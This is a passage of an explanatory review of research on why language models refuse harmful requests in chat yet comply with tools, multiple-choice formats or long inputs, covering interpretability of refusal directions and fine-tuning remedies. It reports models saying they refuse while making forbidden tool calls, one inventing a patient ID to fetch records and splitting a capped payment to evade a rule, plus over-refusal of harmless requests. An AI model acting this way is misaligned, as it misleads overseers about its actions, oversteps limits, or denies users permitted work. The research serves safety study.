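The prompts also differ in wording, since the chat prompts never mention tools while the tool prompts name specific ones. An instruction to use a particular tool is more direct than a general request, and might reduce refusals even if the tool itself made no difference. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the tools.

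They also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Compared with a neutral prompt, explicit safety reminders lowered conditioned divergence from 25% to 3% for Gemma, from 37% to 11% for Llama and from 63% to 39% for Qwen. The reductions for Mistral (25% to 23%) and Command R (8% to 4%) are small enough to be due to chance.

### Refusing in words while making the call

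In one of the healthcare prompts, a user asked Gemma to "quietly" fetch a patient's full record without an access request. Gemma refused and cited privacy law, but in the same response it made a tool call for the record with protected information included. The user had given no patient number, so Gemma made one up.

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested whether six leading models of early 2026 would refuse a request in writing while also making a forbidden tool call. Most of the requests used a jailbreak, a trick for getting around refusal training. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call alongside 211 of its 266 written refusals (79%). The share was 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

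Cartagena and Teixeira scored the text that each model wrote after its last call, so these figures may include cases where a model fetched private data and then declined to pass it on. That is better than handing the data over, but the model still accessed records it shouldn't have. They also found that blocking the forbidden calls reduced leaks of personal data but had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted such calls. A developer who counted only successful violations would miss those attempts.

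The opposite mismatch also occurs. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) gave seven small open models a tool for fetching a web page, along with a harmful request and a relevant web address. About a third of the resulting calls came with a written refusal. Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of the requests, the lowest rate of the seven, but it often answered harmfully from memory instead. Its responses were harmful 67% of the time, the third-highest rate, so counting only calls would have wrongly ranked it as the safest model.

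### The same request with and without tools

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) kept the text of each AgentHarm request fixed and changed the instructions around it, which avoided much of the wording problem. The table shows refusal rates on harmful requests in four of the paper's conditions.

| Model | Chat | Told it is an agent, no tools | Tools shown, told to answer in prose | Tools shown, told to act |
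|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |

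Telling the models that they were agents made little difference to how often they refused. Showing them the tools lowered refusal in all eight models, even when they were instructed to answer in prose, and telling them to act lowered it further. Refusal rates in chat also predicted refusal rates under the instruction to act poorly. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B refused almost equally often in chat but differed by 68 points when told to act.

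However, the researchers used a judge model to score the chat responses, whereas in the conditions with tools they checked whether the model had called a tool that the harmful task required. They may therefore have counted harmful advice without a tool call as a refusal, in which case the true drop in refusals is larger.

However, in chat, the same models also refused between 23% and 61% of AgentHarm's harmless requests, not counting responses that said only that the model lacked the tools. The high refusal rates in chat may therefore partly reflect a general reluctance to attempt such tasks. If tools reduce that reluctance for harmless requests as well, part of the drop in refusals is a gain in usefulness.

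*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested models on identical prompts with and without tools. The models had to handle payments under a rule that capped each transfer at $1,000 and banned splitting larger ones. Without tools, Llama 3.1 70B never gave advice that broke the rule, but with tools it broke or tried to break the rule in 12% to 85% of cases, depending on how the prompt framed the payment. In one example, a model correctly refused in chat to transfer $2,000, but with tools it sent two payments of $1,000. The study is small and covers only two models, and the second, Mistral 7B, did no worse with tools on two of the five kinds of prompt.

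The format of tool descriptions may be part of the reason models refuse less often when given tools. *Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of harmful requests in chat but only 3% of the same requests as an agent. The researchers then had four models judge whether each AgentHarm request was safe before acting on it. The models refused 45% of harmful requests on average when the tool descriptions were in JSON, and 71% when the same information was in plain text. Pan and colleagues suggest that training in tool use teaches models to associate JSON descriptions with taking action. If so, this is a form of mismatched generalisation, because the training includes many examples of acting on such descriptions and few of refusing.

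### Tools for examining images

Tools that only help a model look at a picture also reduce refusals, even though using them is less obviously consequential than sending money. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. The requests came from three public benchmarks with almost 8,000 image-question pairs. One pair is a picture of a pickpocket at work and a question about how to do the same.

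Each model answered with and without four tools that zoom in on the image, label its contents, read any text in it, and run code on it. GPT-5.2 judged the responses and agreed with human annotators on 97 of a sample of 100. The table shows how often six of the models failed to refuse harmful requests, averaged over the three benchmarks.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
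| GLM-5V-Turbo | 38.7% | 51.3% | 12.6 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 30.6% | 41.0% | 10.4 points |
| AdaReasoner-7B | 66.3% | 71.2% | 4.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 25.5% | 4.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.1% | 31.4% | 4.3 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 16.8% | 2.3 points |
| Average of all 11 | 32.3% | 38.0% | 5.7 points |

The failure rate rose for every model on every benchmark. The average increase is modest, but it is a net figure. On one benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 228 requests only when it had no tools and 96 only when it had them. Conditioned divergence would count the 228 but not the 96, which is one reason the percentages in *Behavior Beyond Text* look so much larger.

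The prompts explain little of the increase. In a check on five commercial models, failures rose by 4.2 points with the main prompts and by 3.8 with much shorter ones. The effect also appeared outside the researchers' own software. Google's Gemini 3 Flash failed to refuse 33.1% of the requests in its ordinary form and 48.2% with its built-in image tools, although the researchers couldn't control which tools it used. They report no results for harmless requests, so it is unclear whether tools made the models worse at recognising harm or just more likely to answer requests of any kind.

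### Whether tool outputs bury the request

Takehi and colleagues propose two explanations: the tool outputs dilute the harmful request that came before them, and describing those outputs draws the model away from safety. Even among requests that a model refused both with and without tools, about 52% of responses opened with a description of the image when the model had tools, compared with about 19% when it didn't. This difference may only reflect style, since a model that has just received new details about an image has more to describe.

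Their evidence for dilution comes from two tests. In one, they took requests that a model had refused without tools and sorted them by how many tool calls it made when it had tools. Failures were close to zero with no calls and rose steadily with one, two, and three or more. But the models controlled the number of calls, so the decision to answer could have caused the calls. A model may zoom in to look closely before answering, but it has no reason to do so if it refuses at once.

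The other test is better because the researchers controlled the change. When a model that had used tools was ready to answer, they discarded its answer, repeated the original question and image, and asked again with the tools switched off. This reduced failures by 7.6% on average. The researchers don't specify whether the reduction is relative or in percentage points. A fall of 7.6 points would take the average from 38.0% to 30.4%, below the 32.3% without tools, yet they describe the remedy as partial. A relative reduction fits that description, since it would be about 2.9 points, or half of the increase seen with tools. Some of that reduction could have come from switching off the tools.

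Another experiment tested whether the content of the tool's output matters. The models had only a zoom tool, which was either real or a dummy that returned the original image. They failed to refuse 34.0% of requests with the real tool and 34.2% with the dummy. The effect evidently doesn't require new visual detail, so added context or the act of calling a tool may matter more. The result is consistent with dilution, because the dummy also adds material after the request. The dummy also repeated the original image without reducing failures, which suggests that the reduction in the other test came mostly from repeating the question.

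The dummy's output was still relevant to the request, though, and relevance matters. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) gave eight open models harmful requests with and without web pages, and had GPT-4o score the responses from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

| What the model received | Average harm score |
|---|---|
| The request alone | 1.80 |
| A relevant page pasted into the prompt, then the request | 2.47 |
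| A relevant page fetched with a tool, then the request | 2.44 |
| The request, then a relevant page fetched with a tool | 2.66 |
| The request, then an irrelevant page fetched with a tool | 1.72 |

Pasting in a relevant page, without using a tool, was enough to produce most of the increase. Even pages that argued against the harmful act raised the score, to 2.25 when a tool fetched them. *Behavior Beyond Text* and the image experiments can't separate the effect of relevant material from the effect of tools, because neither includes a condition with relevant material but no tools. Lu and colleagues likewise found that relevant documents lowered safety most.

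The irrelevant page involved both added text and a tool call, but the score stayed close to that for the request alone. This is evidence against any explanation based only on added text or tool calls. However, the prompt asked the models to base their answers on the page, which contained little they could use, so some of the low scores may reflect unhelpful answers rather than refusals.

When the request came before the page, the score was about 0.2 points higher than when it came after. Nawal and colleagues attribute this to commitment, where a model that has already fetched a page for a harmful purpose is less likely to refuse. Dilution would produce the same result, because a request placed before the page is further from the answer. Researchers could test which explanation is right by letting a model fetch the page for the harmful request, then repeating the request before the model answers.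 If commitment is the cause, repeating the request should make little difference.

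## Evidence from inside the models

A model that translates a hateful leaflet may have failed to detect that the text is hateful, or it may have detected this and complied anyway. The response looks the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, researchers examine the numbers the model computes while it processes the prompt. Researchers who don't work for the developer can do this only with open models, such as Llama and Qwen.

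### Activations, layers and the refusal direction

A language model turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B). The vectors then pass through a series of layers (32 in this model). In each layer, an attention mechanism brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network processes each vector separately. The layer adds its results to the vector, so the vector is a running total of the layers' results so far. Its values at a given layer are called activations. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to assign a probability to every possible next token.

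Researchers who study refusal mostly look at the end of the prompt, where the model has read everything and is about to begin its response. A vector of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and the difference between two points gives a direction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found one that is closely tied to refusal. They ran harmful and harmless instructions through a model, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

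r = (1/n) · Σ x(h) − (1/m) · Σ x(b)

Here x(h) is the activation vector for a harmful instruction h, x(b) is the vector for a harmless instruction b, and n and m are the numbers of instructions (128 of each). All the vectors come from the same layer and position in the prompt. The subtraction cancels what the two groups share, such as being short English instructions.

Suppose activations had only two numbers. Two harmful prompts at (3, 4) and (5, 2) average (4, 3), and two harmless prompts at (2, −1) and (0, −1) average (1, −1). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives r = (3, 4), which has a length of 5. The strength of the signal in any prompt is its projection onto r, which is the sum of the products of the matching numbers, divided by the length of r. This gives 4.8 for the harmful average and −0.2 for the harmless one. A harmful request in an unfamiliar format might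 land at (4, −2). Its projection is (4 × 3 − 2 × 4) / 5 = 0.8, which is much closer to that of the harmless average.

Some researchers instead report cosine similarity, which also divides by the length of the prompt's vector. It depends only on the angle between the two vectors and ranges from −1 to 1. In the example, it is 0.96 for the harmful average, −0.14 for the harmless average and 0.18 for the request in the unfamiliar format.

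A direction that separates two groups of prompts may not affect the model's behavior, so Arditi and colleagues changed the activations and observed the responses. In 13 open chat models, adding the direction r made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them refuse far fewer harmful ones. With r added, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Interventions like these are the main way to test whether an internal signal affects refusal or merely accompanies it.

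### More than one direction

Later work suggests that refusal is more complicated than this. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of non-compliance, including refusals of harmful requests, of requests with missing information, and of requests for things the model can't do. The directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other, so they were related but distinct. Adding any of them had much the same effect on how often the model refused both harmful and harmless prompts, but they differed mainly in how they made it refuse. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) similarly separates refusals due to a lack of knowledge from refusals for safety, and links each direction to the reason the model gives. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) report in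 *Beyond a Single Direction* that refusal in a reasoning model also depends on the reasoning that the model writes before its answer.

Maskey and colleagues found that activations around layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B grouped prompts mainly by task, with translation prompts in one cluster and sentiment prompts in another. Refusals of harmful requests still had much in common across tasks, and a single direction accounted for about 80% of the variation in the directions computed for each task. Over-refusals, where the model refuses a harmless request, were more specific to the task. An over-refused translation prompt stayed close to the other translation prompts, and the average over-refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the general refusal direction.

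This suggests that developers can't fix over-refusal just by reducing refusal in general. When the researchers tried that, mistaken refusals fell by 30 percentage points and correct ones by 45. But the main analysis had only 48 over-refusals, all from translation and sentiment analysis. The harmful and harmless texts also came largely from different datasets, so differences in content may explain part of the result.

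The experiment helps explain why a model might refuse a court's translation work, but it is less useful for explaining why a model complies when it shouldn't. No published study appears to have tracked the refusal signal for one harmful text as the task changes from a question to a summary or a translation. The best internal evidence on changed formats comes from multiple-choice questions and tool use.

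### Multiple choice

Epifantsev and colleagues looked for the refusal signal in the weapons and hacking questions that Llama-3.1-8B often refused in open form but answered as multiple choice. They computed the refusal direction from a separate set of prompts by subtracting the model's average activation on prompts it answered from its average activation on prompts it refused. The table gives approximate cosine similarities at layer 11, where this direction was clearest.

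| Prompts | Similarity to the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, for reference | 0.34 |
| Open questions that the model usually refused | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| The same questions as multiple choice | 0.035 to 0.038 |
| Harmless prompts, for reference | 0.03 |

The values are small partly because the space has so many dimensions. The similarity between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 0.016, so 0.11 is well above chance, though much lower than the value for the harmful reference prompts. The same questions looked almost harmless on this measure when posed as multiple choice.

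A small shift in all activations, caused by the change of format regardless of content, can't explain the result by itself. In open form, the similarity was higher for questions that the model refused more often, whereas in multiple choice it was about the same for all of them. A uniform shift would have lowered the values but kept the differences between questions.

The researchers also tracked how Llama's answer formed across its layers, using a tuned lens, which translates each layer's activations into a prediction of the next token. Almost all of Llama's refusals began with "I", as in "I can't", but only 1.7% of its other responses did, so they used the probability of "I" to measure refusal. For open questions that the model tended to refuse, this probability rose gradually from about layer 11. For multiple-choice questions, it stayed near zero, and the probability of the correct letter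 jumped between layers 15 and 18. The jump looked the same whether or not the model would have refused the open version of the question.

Epifantsev and colleagues conclude that choosing a letter competes with refusing. To test this, they switched off the ten attention heads (separate units of the attention mechanism) that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from 77% to about 65%, and the probability of "I", which can begin a refusal, rose from under 1% to about 5%. Switching off random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. The competition therefore seems real, but removing part of it brought back very little refusal.

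The timing also suggests that competition is only part of the explanation. The refusal signal was already weak at layer 11, before the letter emerged at layer 15. Later layers can't affect earlier ones, so something in the prompt must have weakened the signal first.

The most likely cause is the instruction to output only a letter. When the researchers gave the model the question and options, the probability that its response began with "I" was about 0.5 without that instruction and about 0.05 with it. Telling the model only that this was a multiple-choice question left the probability between 0.34 and 0.52. Some of the drop is trivial, since a model that follows the instruction can't begin with "I". But the result shows that answer options alone don't prevent refusal, and it is consistent with the earlier finding that models refuse again when the permitted answers include a refusal.

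Qwen3-8B gave much weaker results. The probability it assigned to the correct letter also jumped, between layers 22 and 25, but its similarity to the refusal direction was near zero in both formats, and switching off attention heads didn't bring refusal back. Qwen had refused few of the open questions, so the comparison used only 67 of them. The explanation of what happens inside models on multiple-choice questions therefore depends mostly on one small model.

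### Tools

Gupta and colleagues took the same approach to requests that models refused in chat but carried out with tools. For each of their five models, they computed a direction from harmful and harmless chat prompts, then measured the projection onto it for matched harmful requests with and without tools. The average projection was smaller with tools in every model except Llama-3.1-70B.

A weaker signal also predicted unsafe calls, with an AUC (area under the curve) between 0.76 and 0.86 for the five models. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen run with an unsafe call has a weaker signal than a randomly chosen run without one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect prediction is 1.

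To test whether the weak signal caused the unsafe calls, the researchers restored it. They reran each tool prompt with the projection set to its value for the matching chat prompt and counted how many unsafe calls disappeared.

| Model | Signal weaker with tools | AUC | Unsafe calls reversed | Replaced by a safe call | Replaced by no call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 0.81 | 24% | 9% | 15% |
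| Mistral-7B | Yes | 0.76 | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | Yes | 0.77 | 34% | 6% | 29% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Yes | 0.79 | 90% | 3% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No | 0.86 | 13% | 3% | 9% |

Restoring the lost signal reversed nearly all the unsafe calls only in Gemma, which had made only about 39 on 300 prompts. This suggests that losing the signal isn't the whole cause. In all five models, most of the reversals came from making no call at all, and 80% to 96% of the calls that the models still made were unsafe. The signal seems to affect whether a model acts more than what it does when it acts. In Mistral and Llama, strengthening the signal further until it eliminated nearly all unsafe calls also eliminated 87% to 90% of calls on harmless requests.

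It is also somewhat unclear what the signal represents. Removing the direction made three of the models refuse fewer harmful chat requests, as expected if the direction drives refusal, but it made Qwen and Gemma refuse more. For Llama, a direction computed from tool prompts had a cosine similarity of only 0.21 with the one from chat prompts, so measuring along the chat direction could have missed a change that tools caused.

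Rodríguez and colleagues tested whether models still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones when they have tools. In each of eight open models, they computed one direction that separated the two kinds of request in chat, and another that did so when the model had tools. The chat direction also separated harmful from harmless prompts with tools, with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.91, so the information that a request was harmful was still present.

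That information related to refusal differently in chat and with tools. The researchers measured how harmful each request appeared from the model's activations and compared this reading with how often the model refused. In chat, the models refused harmful requests even when the reading was low. With tools, they usually complied unless the reading passed a higher threshold. Among the third of harmful requests with the lowest readings, refusal rates were between 43 and 98 percentage points lower with tools than in chat.

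These results could be consistent with the weaker signal that Gupta and colleagues measured, even though both groups computed directions by contrasting harmful and harmless prompts. A weaker signal doesn't have to mean that the model failed to detect the harm, because tools could lower the signal for all requests and leave harmful ones just as easy to distinguish from harmless ones. Rodríguez and colleagues found some support for this explanation: tools shifted activations along the harm direction, but no more than along random directions.

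The threshold comparison assumes that a given reading means the same thing in both settings, which is uncertain. The chat and tool directions had cosine similarities of 0.22 to 0.71, whereas directions computed from two halves of the same data had similarities of at least 0.94. The models also seem to use partly different neurons in the two settings. In seven of the eight models, the harm signal in one setting weakened more when the researchers switched off the neurons most specific to that setting than when they switched off those most specific to the other. The researchers also scored refusals differently in chat and with tools, which could affect the size of the gap between thresholds.

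Other evidence suggests that recognising harm is separate from refusing it. *SafeDepth* (2026), a study of models that can skip some of their layers, describes a few cases where harmful intent was clearly readable at layer 16, but whether the model refused depended on whether it used or skipped a single later layer.

The tool experiments therefore support the idea that a change of format can stop refusal from being triggered even when the model has registered the harm. The multiple-choice experiment supports only the claim about refusal, because it measured the refusal signal and didn't separately test whether the model registered the harm. Neither result shows how the problem arose. Mismatched generalisation would explain both, but Rodríguez and colleagues point out that the difference could come from pre-training, instruction tuning, safety training, training in tool use, or some combination.

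### Long documents

No published study appears to have measured how the refusal signal in a chat model changes as the document around a harmful passage gets longer. The closest evidence comes from studies of systems that detect harm, compressed inputs, and long stretches of reasoning.

Chen and colleagues' LongGuard study measured attention, which determines how much each earlier token contributes to a guard model's verdict. As the harmless text grew from its shortest to its longest, the share of attention on the harmful passage fell by a factor of three to five in all six guard models tested. The models' preference for the verdict "unsafe" over "safe" also shrank. Neither happened when copies of the harmful passage filled the input, so these measurements also point to dilution. Increasing attention to the passage in a few selected heads raised the detection rate by up to 6.4 points. This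 recovered only a small part of the loss on long inputs, so either those heads are a small part of the mechanism or attention is only part of the problem.

A guard model is built to give a verdict, however, while a chat model may be asked to do something else, such as summarise a file. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, studied a chat model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's activations, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on short prompts, then tested them on other short requests and on requests they had padded with code, to as many as a million tokens.

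| Probe | Short harmful requests missed | Long harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| Averages a score over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Weights tokens by learned importance | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Uses the highest-scoring short stretch of text | 8.6% | 3.0% |

The first probe fails on long prompts because it averages scores across all tokens, so harmless tokens can outweigh the harmful ones. Suppose that each of 50 harmful tokens scores 10, every other token scores −1, and the probe raises an alarm when the average is above zero. In a prompt of 500 tokens the average is 0.1 and the probe raises the alarm, but in a prompt of a million tokens the average is almost exactly −1 and the probe misses the harmful request.

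The third probe succeeded without any long training examples, so the signs of harm must still have been present somewhere in the activations. This information can therefore survive in very long prompts even when a method that combines it across the whole input loses it. But the probes only monitor the model, so their success doesn't show whether the information reaches the end of the prompt, where the model begins its response, or whether it leads to refusal there.

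Compression tests the refusal signal more directly. Some systems handle long texts by turning them into a smaller set of vectors that preserve the meaning. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (Nguyen and Lin, 2026) reports that compressing entire harmful requests this way lowered the refusal rate from 63% to 11% for one version of Mistral-7B and from 96% to 37% for Llama-3.1-8B. Nguyen and Lin examined the activations of two models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, and the signal along the refusal direction collapsed in both.

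Yet Llama-2-7B still refused 86% of the compressed requests, down from 97%, so a collapsed signal doesn't always mean that refusal has collapsed. A direction computed from ordinary text may fit compressed input badly, and the same could be true of very long documents. The requests were also short, and compression systems normally compress only the document, not the user's request.

Length affects the refusal signal in at least one related case. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that Qwen3-14B's refusal signal for harmful requests weakened as the accompanying reasoning grew from about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens, while the signal for harmless requests changed little.

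Researchers could study documents directly by keeping the hateful leaflet fixed, lengthening the file around it, and measuring the harm and refusal signals at the end of the prompt. If the harm signal faded, the likely causes would be dilution or a loss of reading ability. If the harm signal stayed strong while the refusal signal faded, a lack of long safety examples in training would be a better explanation, and adding them would be more likely to help.

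## Experiments that add the missing cases to training, or add a filter

If a model translates hateful texts because its safety training contained no harmful translation requests, adding such requests should teach it to refuse them. Jan and colleagues tested this in 2024. Other researchers have added harmful documents or long inputs to the training data. Developers can also filter a model's inputs and outputs without changing the model. All of these methods can also block harmless requests.

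### Safety examples for several tasks

Jan and colleagues made four versions each of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.1-8B by fine-tuning them as a company might, on 1,000 harmless examples of a single task: summarising scientific papers, writing code, translating French into English, or labelling the sentiment of financial news. They then repeated the fine-tuning with safety examples added, equal in number to 20% of the harmless ones. In one run these came from Safety-Tuned Llamas, which covers only requests to write text, and in another from MultiTaskBench, a set of 2,020 prompts that the team compiled for text, code, translation and classification.

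The table gives the attack success rate on harmful translation and classification prompts, averaged over the four versions of each model.

| Model and test | No safety examples | Text-only safety examples | Four-task safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, translation | 92.9% | 52.5% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, classification | 63.4% | 12.5% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, translation | 8.7% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
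| Gemini 1.5 Flash, classification | 42.5% | 18.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, translation | 77.4% | 52.5% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, classification | 84.6% | 42.7% | 9.1% |

For the GPT-4o-mini version tuned on summarising, the translation rate was 93.9% without safety examples, 61.2% with text-only ones and 4.1% with the four-task set. Both safety sets had the same number of examples, so the difference between them must come from what they contained. This is the most direct evidence that missing examples cause much of the gap between tasks. It also suggests that closing the gap takes few examples, since about 200 were enough.

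The text-only examples also helped, lowering GPT-4o-mini's classification rate from 63% to 13% even though none of them included classification. A strict version of the missing-data explanation doesn't predict this. Refusal therefore carries over between tasks, but unevenly.

The four-task set was least effective for the Llama version tuned on translation. Its translation rate was 98% without safety examples, 98% with text-only ones and 35% with the four-task set. This version had just trained on 1,000 translation requests that it was supposed to answer. If the safety sample was balanced across tasks, only about 50 examples taught it to refuse a translation request.

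Two features of the design make the result harder to interpret. The four-task set took some of its translation prompts from a collection of toxic comments, so it resembled the test prompts in subject as well as in task. Text-only examples about the same hateful material would have been a fairer comparison. The harmless fine-tuning had also weakened Llama's refusals, raising the share of translation prompts it answered from 29% to as much as 100%, so the safety examples were partly reversing the effect of that fine-tuning. GPT-4o-mini's result is more informative about the original gap, because that model answered 92% of the translation prompts before any tuning.

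Another experiment helps explain why the text-only examples did less. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, sorted harmful prompts into those a model already refused and those it answered, then trained the model to give the same one-sentence refusal to each group. In all three models they tested, training on the prompts the model had answered improved safety more. Jan and colleagues' models already refused nearly all harmful requests for text, so most of the text-only examples probably taught them little.

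Zhang and colleagues also used the models' activations to pick the safety examples where the model's response fell furthest short of a refusal. They added safety examples equal to 1% of the fine-tuning data. Across seven fine-tuning tasks, attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded 59% of the time on average with randomly chosen examples and 14% with selected ones. They didn't vary the task of the safety examples, but their result suggests that developers should look for the tasks where a model currently fails before collecting more data.

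### The cost of the four-task examples

Jan and colleagues measured over-refusal with harmless prompts from the same sources as the fine-tuning data. Adding the four-task set reduced the share of prompts that GPT-4o-mini and Llama answered by at most four percentage points. Gemini's share fell more, from 94.6% to 82.7% on summarising and from 95.2% to 82.8% on translation.

These prompts were too easy to reveal over-refusal, the most likely side effect. They concerned scientific papers and financial news, but models mostly over-refuse harmless requests that look alarming, such as a court's request to translate a description of an assault. The four-task set also teaches models to refuse to classify harmful texts, even though content moderators need models to classify them. Under OpenAI's rule on user-supplied text, many of the refusals counted as successes here would be errors.

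The experiment doesn't include long inputs or test whether training on four tasks carries over to a fifth. It also doesn't test harmful summaries, although summarising was one of the fine-tuning tasks.

### Harmful documents and unseen tasks

Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Task Defense*, did test unseen tasks. They collected 2,000 harmful documents, averaging about 700 tokens, and paired each with a task prompt and a refusal. They mixed between 10 and 2,000 of these examples with 20,000 harmless ones from Alpaca, the general instruction dataset, and fine-tuned two small models from Meta, Llama 1 and Llama 2. In the main experiment, they trained each fine-tuned model on refusals from only one task and tested it on four others.

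The table gives the results when all the refusals were for summarising. The middle columns show how often the models processed harmful documents for the four other tasks, where lower is better. The last two columns show how often they summarised ordinary news articles, where higher is better.

| Refusals in training | Llama 1, harmful documents | Llama 2, harmful documents | Llama 1, news | Llama 2, news |
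|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.2% | 93.5% | 99% | 97% |
| 100 | 86.8% | 55.3% | 99% | 97% |
| 500 | 57.5% | 38.0% | 82% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 46.5% | 47.0% | 22% | 98% |
| 2,000 | 22.0% | 46.3% | 28% | 98% |

After training on 500 examples of refusing to summarise harmful documents, Llama 2 also refused most harmful documents in tasks for which it had seen no refusal examples. It still summarised nearly all the news articles and 93% of a set of harmless texts from BeaverTails. But it processed 38% of the harmful documents, and training on more refusals of the same kind didn't help.

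When Llama 1 reached its lowest figure, 22%, it was also refusing to summarise most news articles and more than a third of the harmless BeaverTails texts. The harmless training examples may be part of the reason. They came from Alpaca, which consists mostly of short instructions, while every refusal example included a document, so a model could lower its training loss by refusing whenever it received a document. Llama 2 trained on the same data without learning to refuse harmless documents this way, so the data alone can't explain it.

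Fu, Xiao and colleagues conclude that safety training on summarising, which earlier work had found to be the most vulnerable task, gives the best protection across tasks. Their figures support this for Llama 2 when the training includes 100 or more refusals. For Llama 1, training on refusals in other tasks carried over better until the number of refusals reached 2,000, and by then the model was also refusing most news articles.

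Training on refusals for a variety of tasks seems to matter more than which single task is chosen. Llama 2 was particularly hard to train to refuse requests to correct capital letters. After training on 500 refusals for that task, it still processed 75% of harmful documents when asked to correct their capitals. When the 500 refusals were spread evenly over five tasks, it processed 30%, even though only about 100 of the refusals concerned capital letters. For Llama 1, however, spreading the refusals made over-refusal worse. After 500 refusals spread over the tasks, it summarised only 29% of news articles, compared with 82% when all 500 were for summarising.

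### Long safety examples

The documents in *Cross-Task Defense* would fit on a page or two. Huang, Liu and colleagues trained models on much longer documents, of up to 32,000 tokens. Their training examples include misleading questions about harmless documents, harmful passages hidden in long texts, and long runs of harmful conversations.

Huang, Liu and colleagues made a second version of the training set with the same questions and responses but without the long documents, to separate the effect of the documents from that of the questions. They mixed each safety set with an equal amount of LongAlign, a collection of ordinary long-document tasks. The table shows the share of LongSafetyBench questions for which the model chose the safe response.

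| Safety examples in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| hh-rlhf, short | 44.7% | 52.3% |
| BeaverTails, short | 46.4% | 50.8% |
| LongSafety, long texts removed | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| LongSafety, complete | 54.5% | 63.7% |

Training on standard short safety data barely helped. Training on the LongSafety questions without their documents produced more than 60% of the full improvement in both models, and including the documents added another four or five points. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from covering the right kinds of request, and a smaller part from showing them in long inputs. That smaller part may not be due to length alone, because the control removed the documents entirely instead of shortening them.

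Training on long examples also improved safety on short prompts. On a test of disguised short requests, Llama's safety score rose from 6% to 34% with the complete set, but only to 14% with the shortened one. A long safety example might therefore improve safety more than a short one, though it takes more compute to train on.

The training also carried over to unseen tasks. Across six models, scores rose by an average of about 12 points on the five test tasks left out of the training set, but by only about one point on the five it included. This is puzzling, because a model that generalised from the trained tasks should improve more on those tasks. The models may have learned a general preference for cautious-sounding options. The benchmark is multiple choice, and a model can choose a safe answer without being inclined to write one, or the reverse, as ChatGLM2 and MOSS showed in *Fake Alignment*.

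All six models also improved when the researchers raised the test limit to 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, beyond the training length. Qwen2.5-7B gained 15 points at both limits, while Llama-3.1-8B gained three points at 64,000 and one at 128,000. The test inputs average 42,000 tokens, though, so raising the limit from 64,000 to 128,000 probably changed few of them.

The trained models kept their general-knowledge scores and improved on ordinary long-document tasks. Huang, Liu and colleagues didn't report how often the models refused harmless questions about alarming documents. This omission matters because Llama 1 refused too often in the previous experiment when it received whole documents.

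### Harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones

Safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests when the harmless examples in its training data are badly chosen. Xue and colleagues' uncensored Llama 3, for example, learned to refuse school mathematics when its harmless examples came from Alpaca, but not when they were matched to the harmful prompts. The table gives refusal rates on four harmless tests and the attack success rate on SorryBench, a set of plain harmful requests.

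| Test | Before safety training | With general harmless data | With matched harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, refused | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| Database questions, refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| General conversation, refused | 5% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
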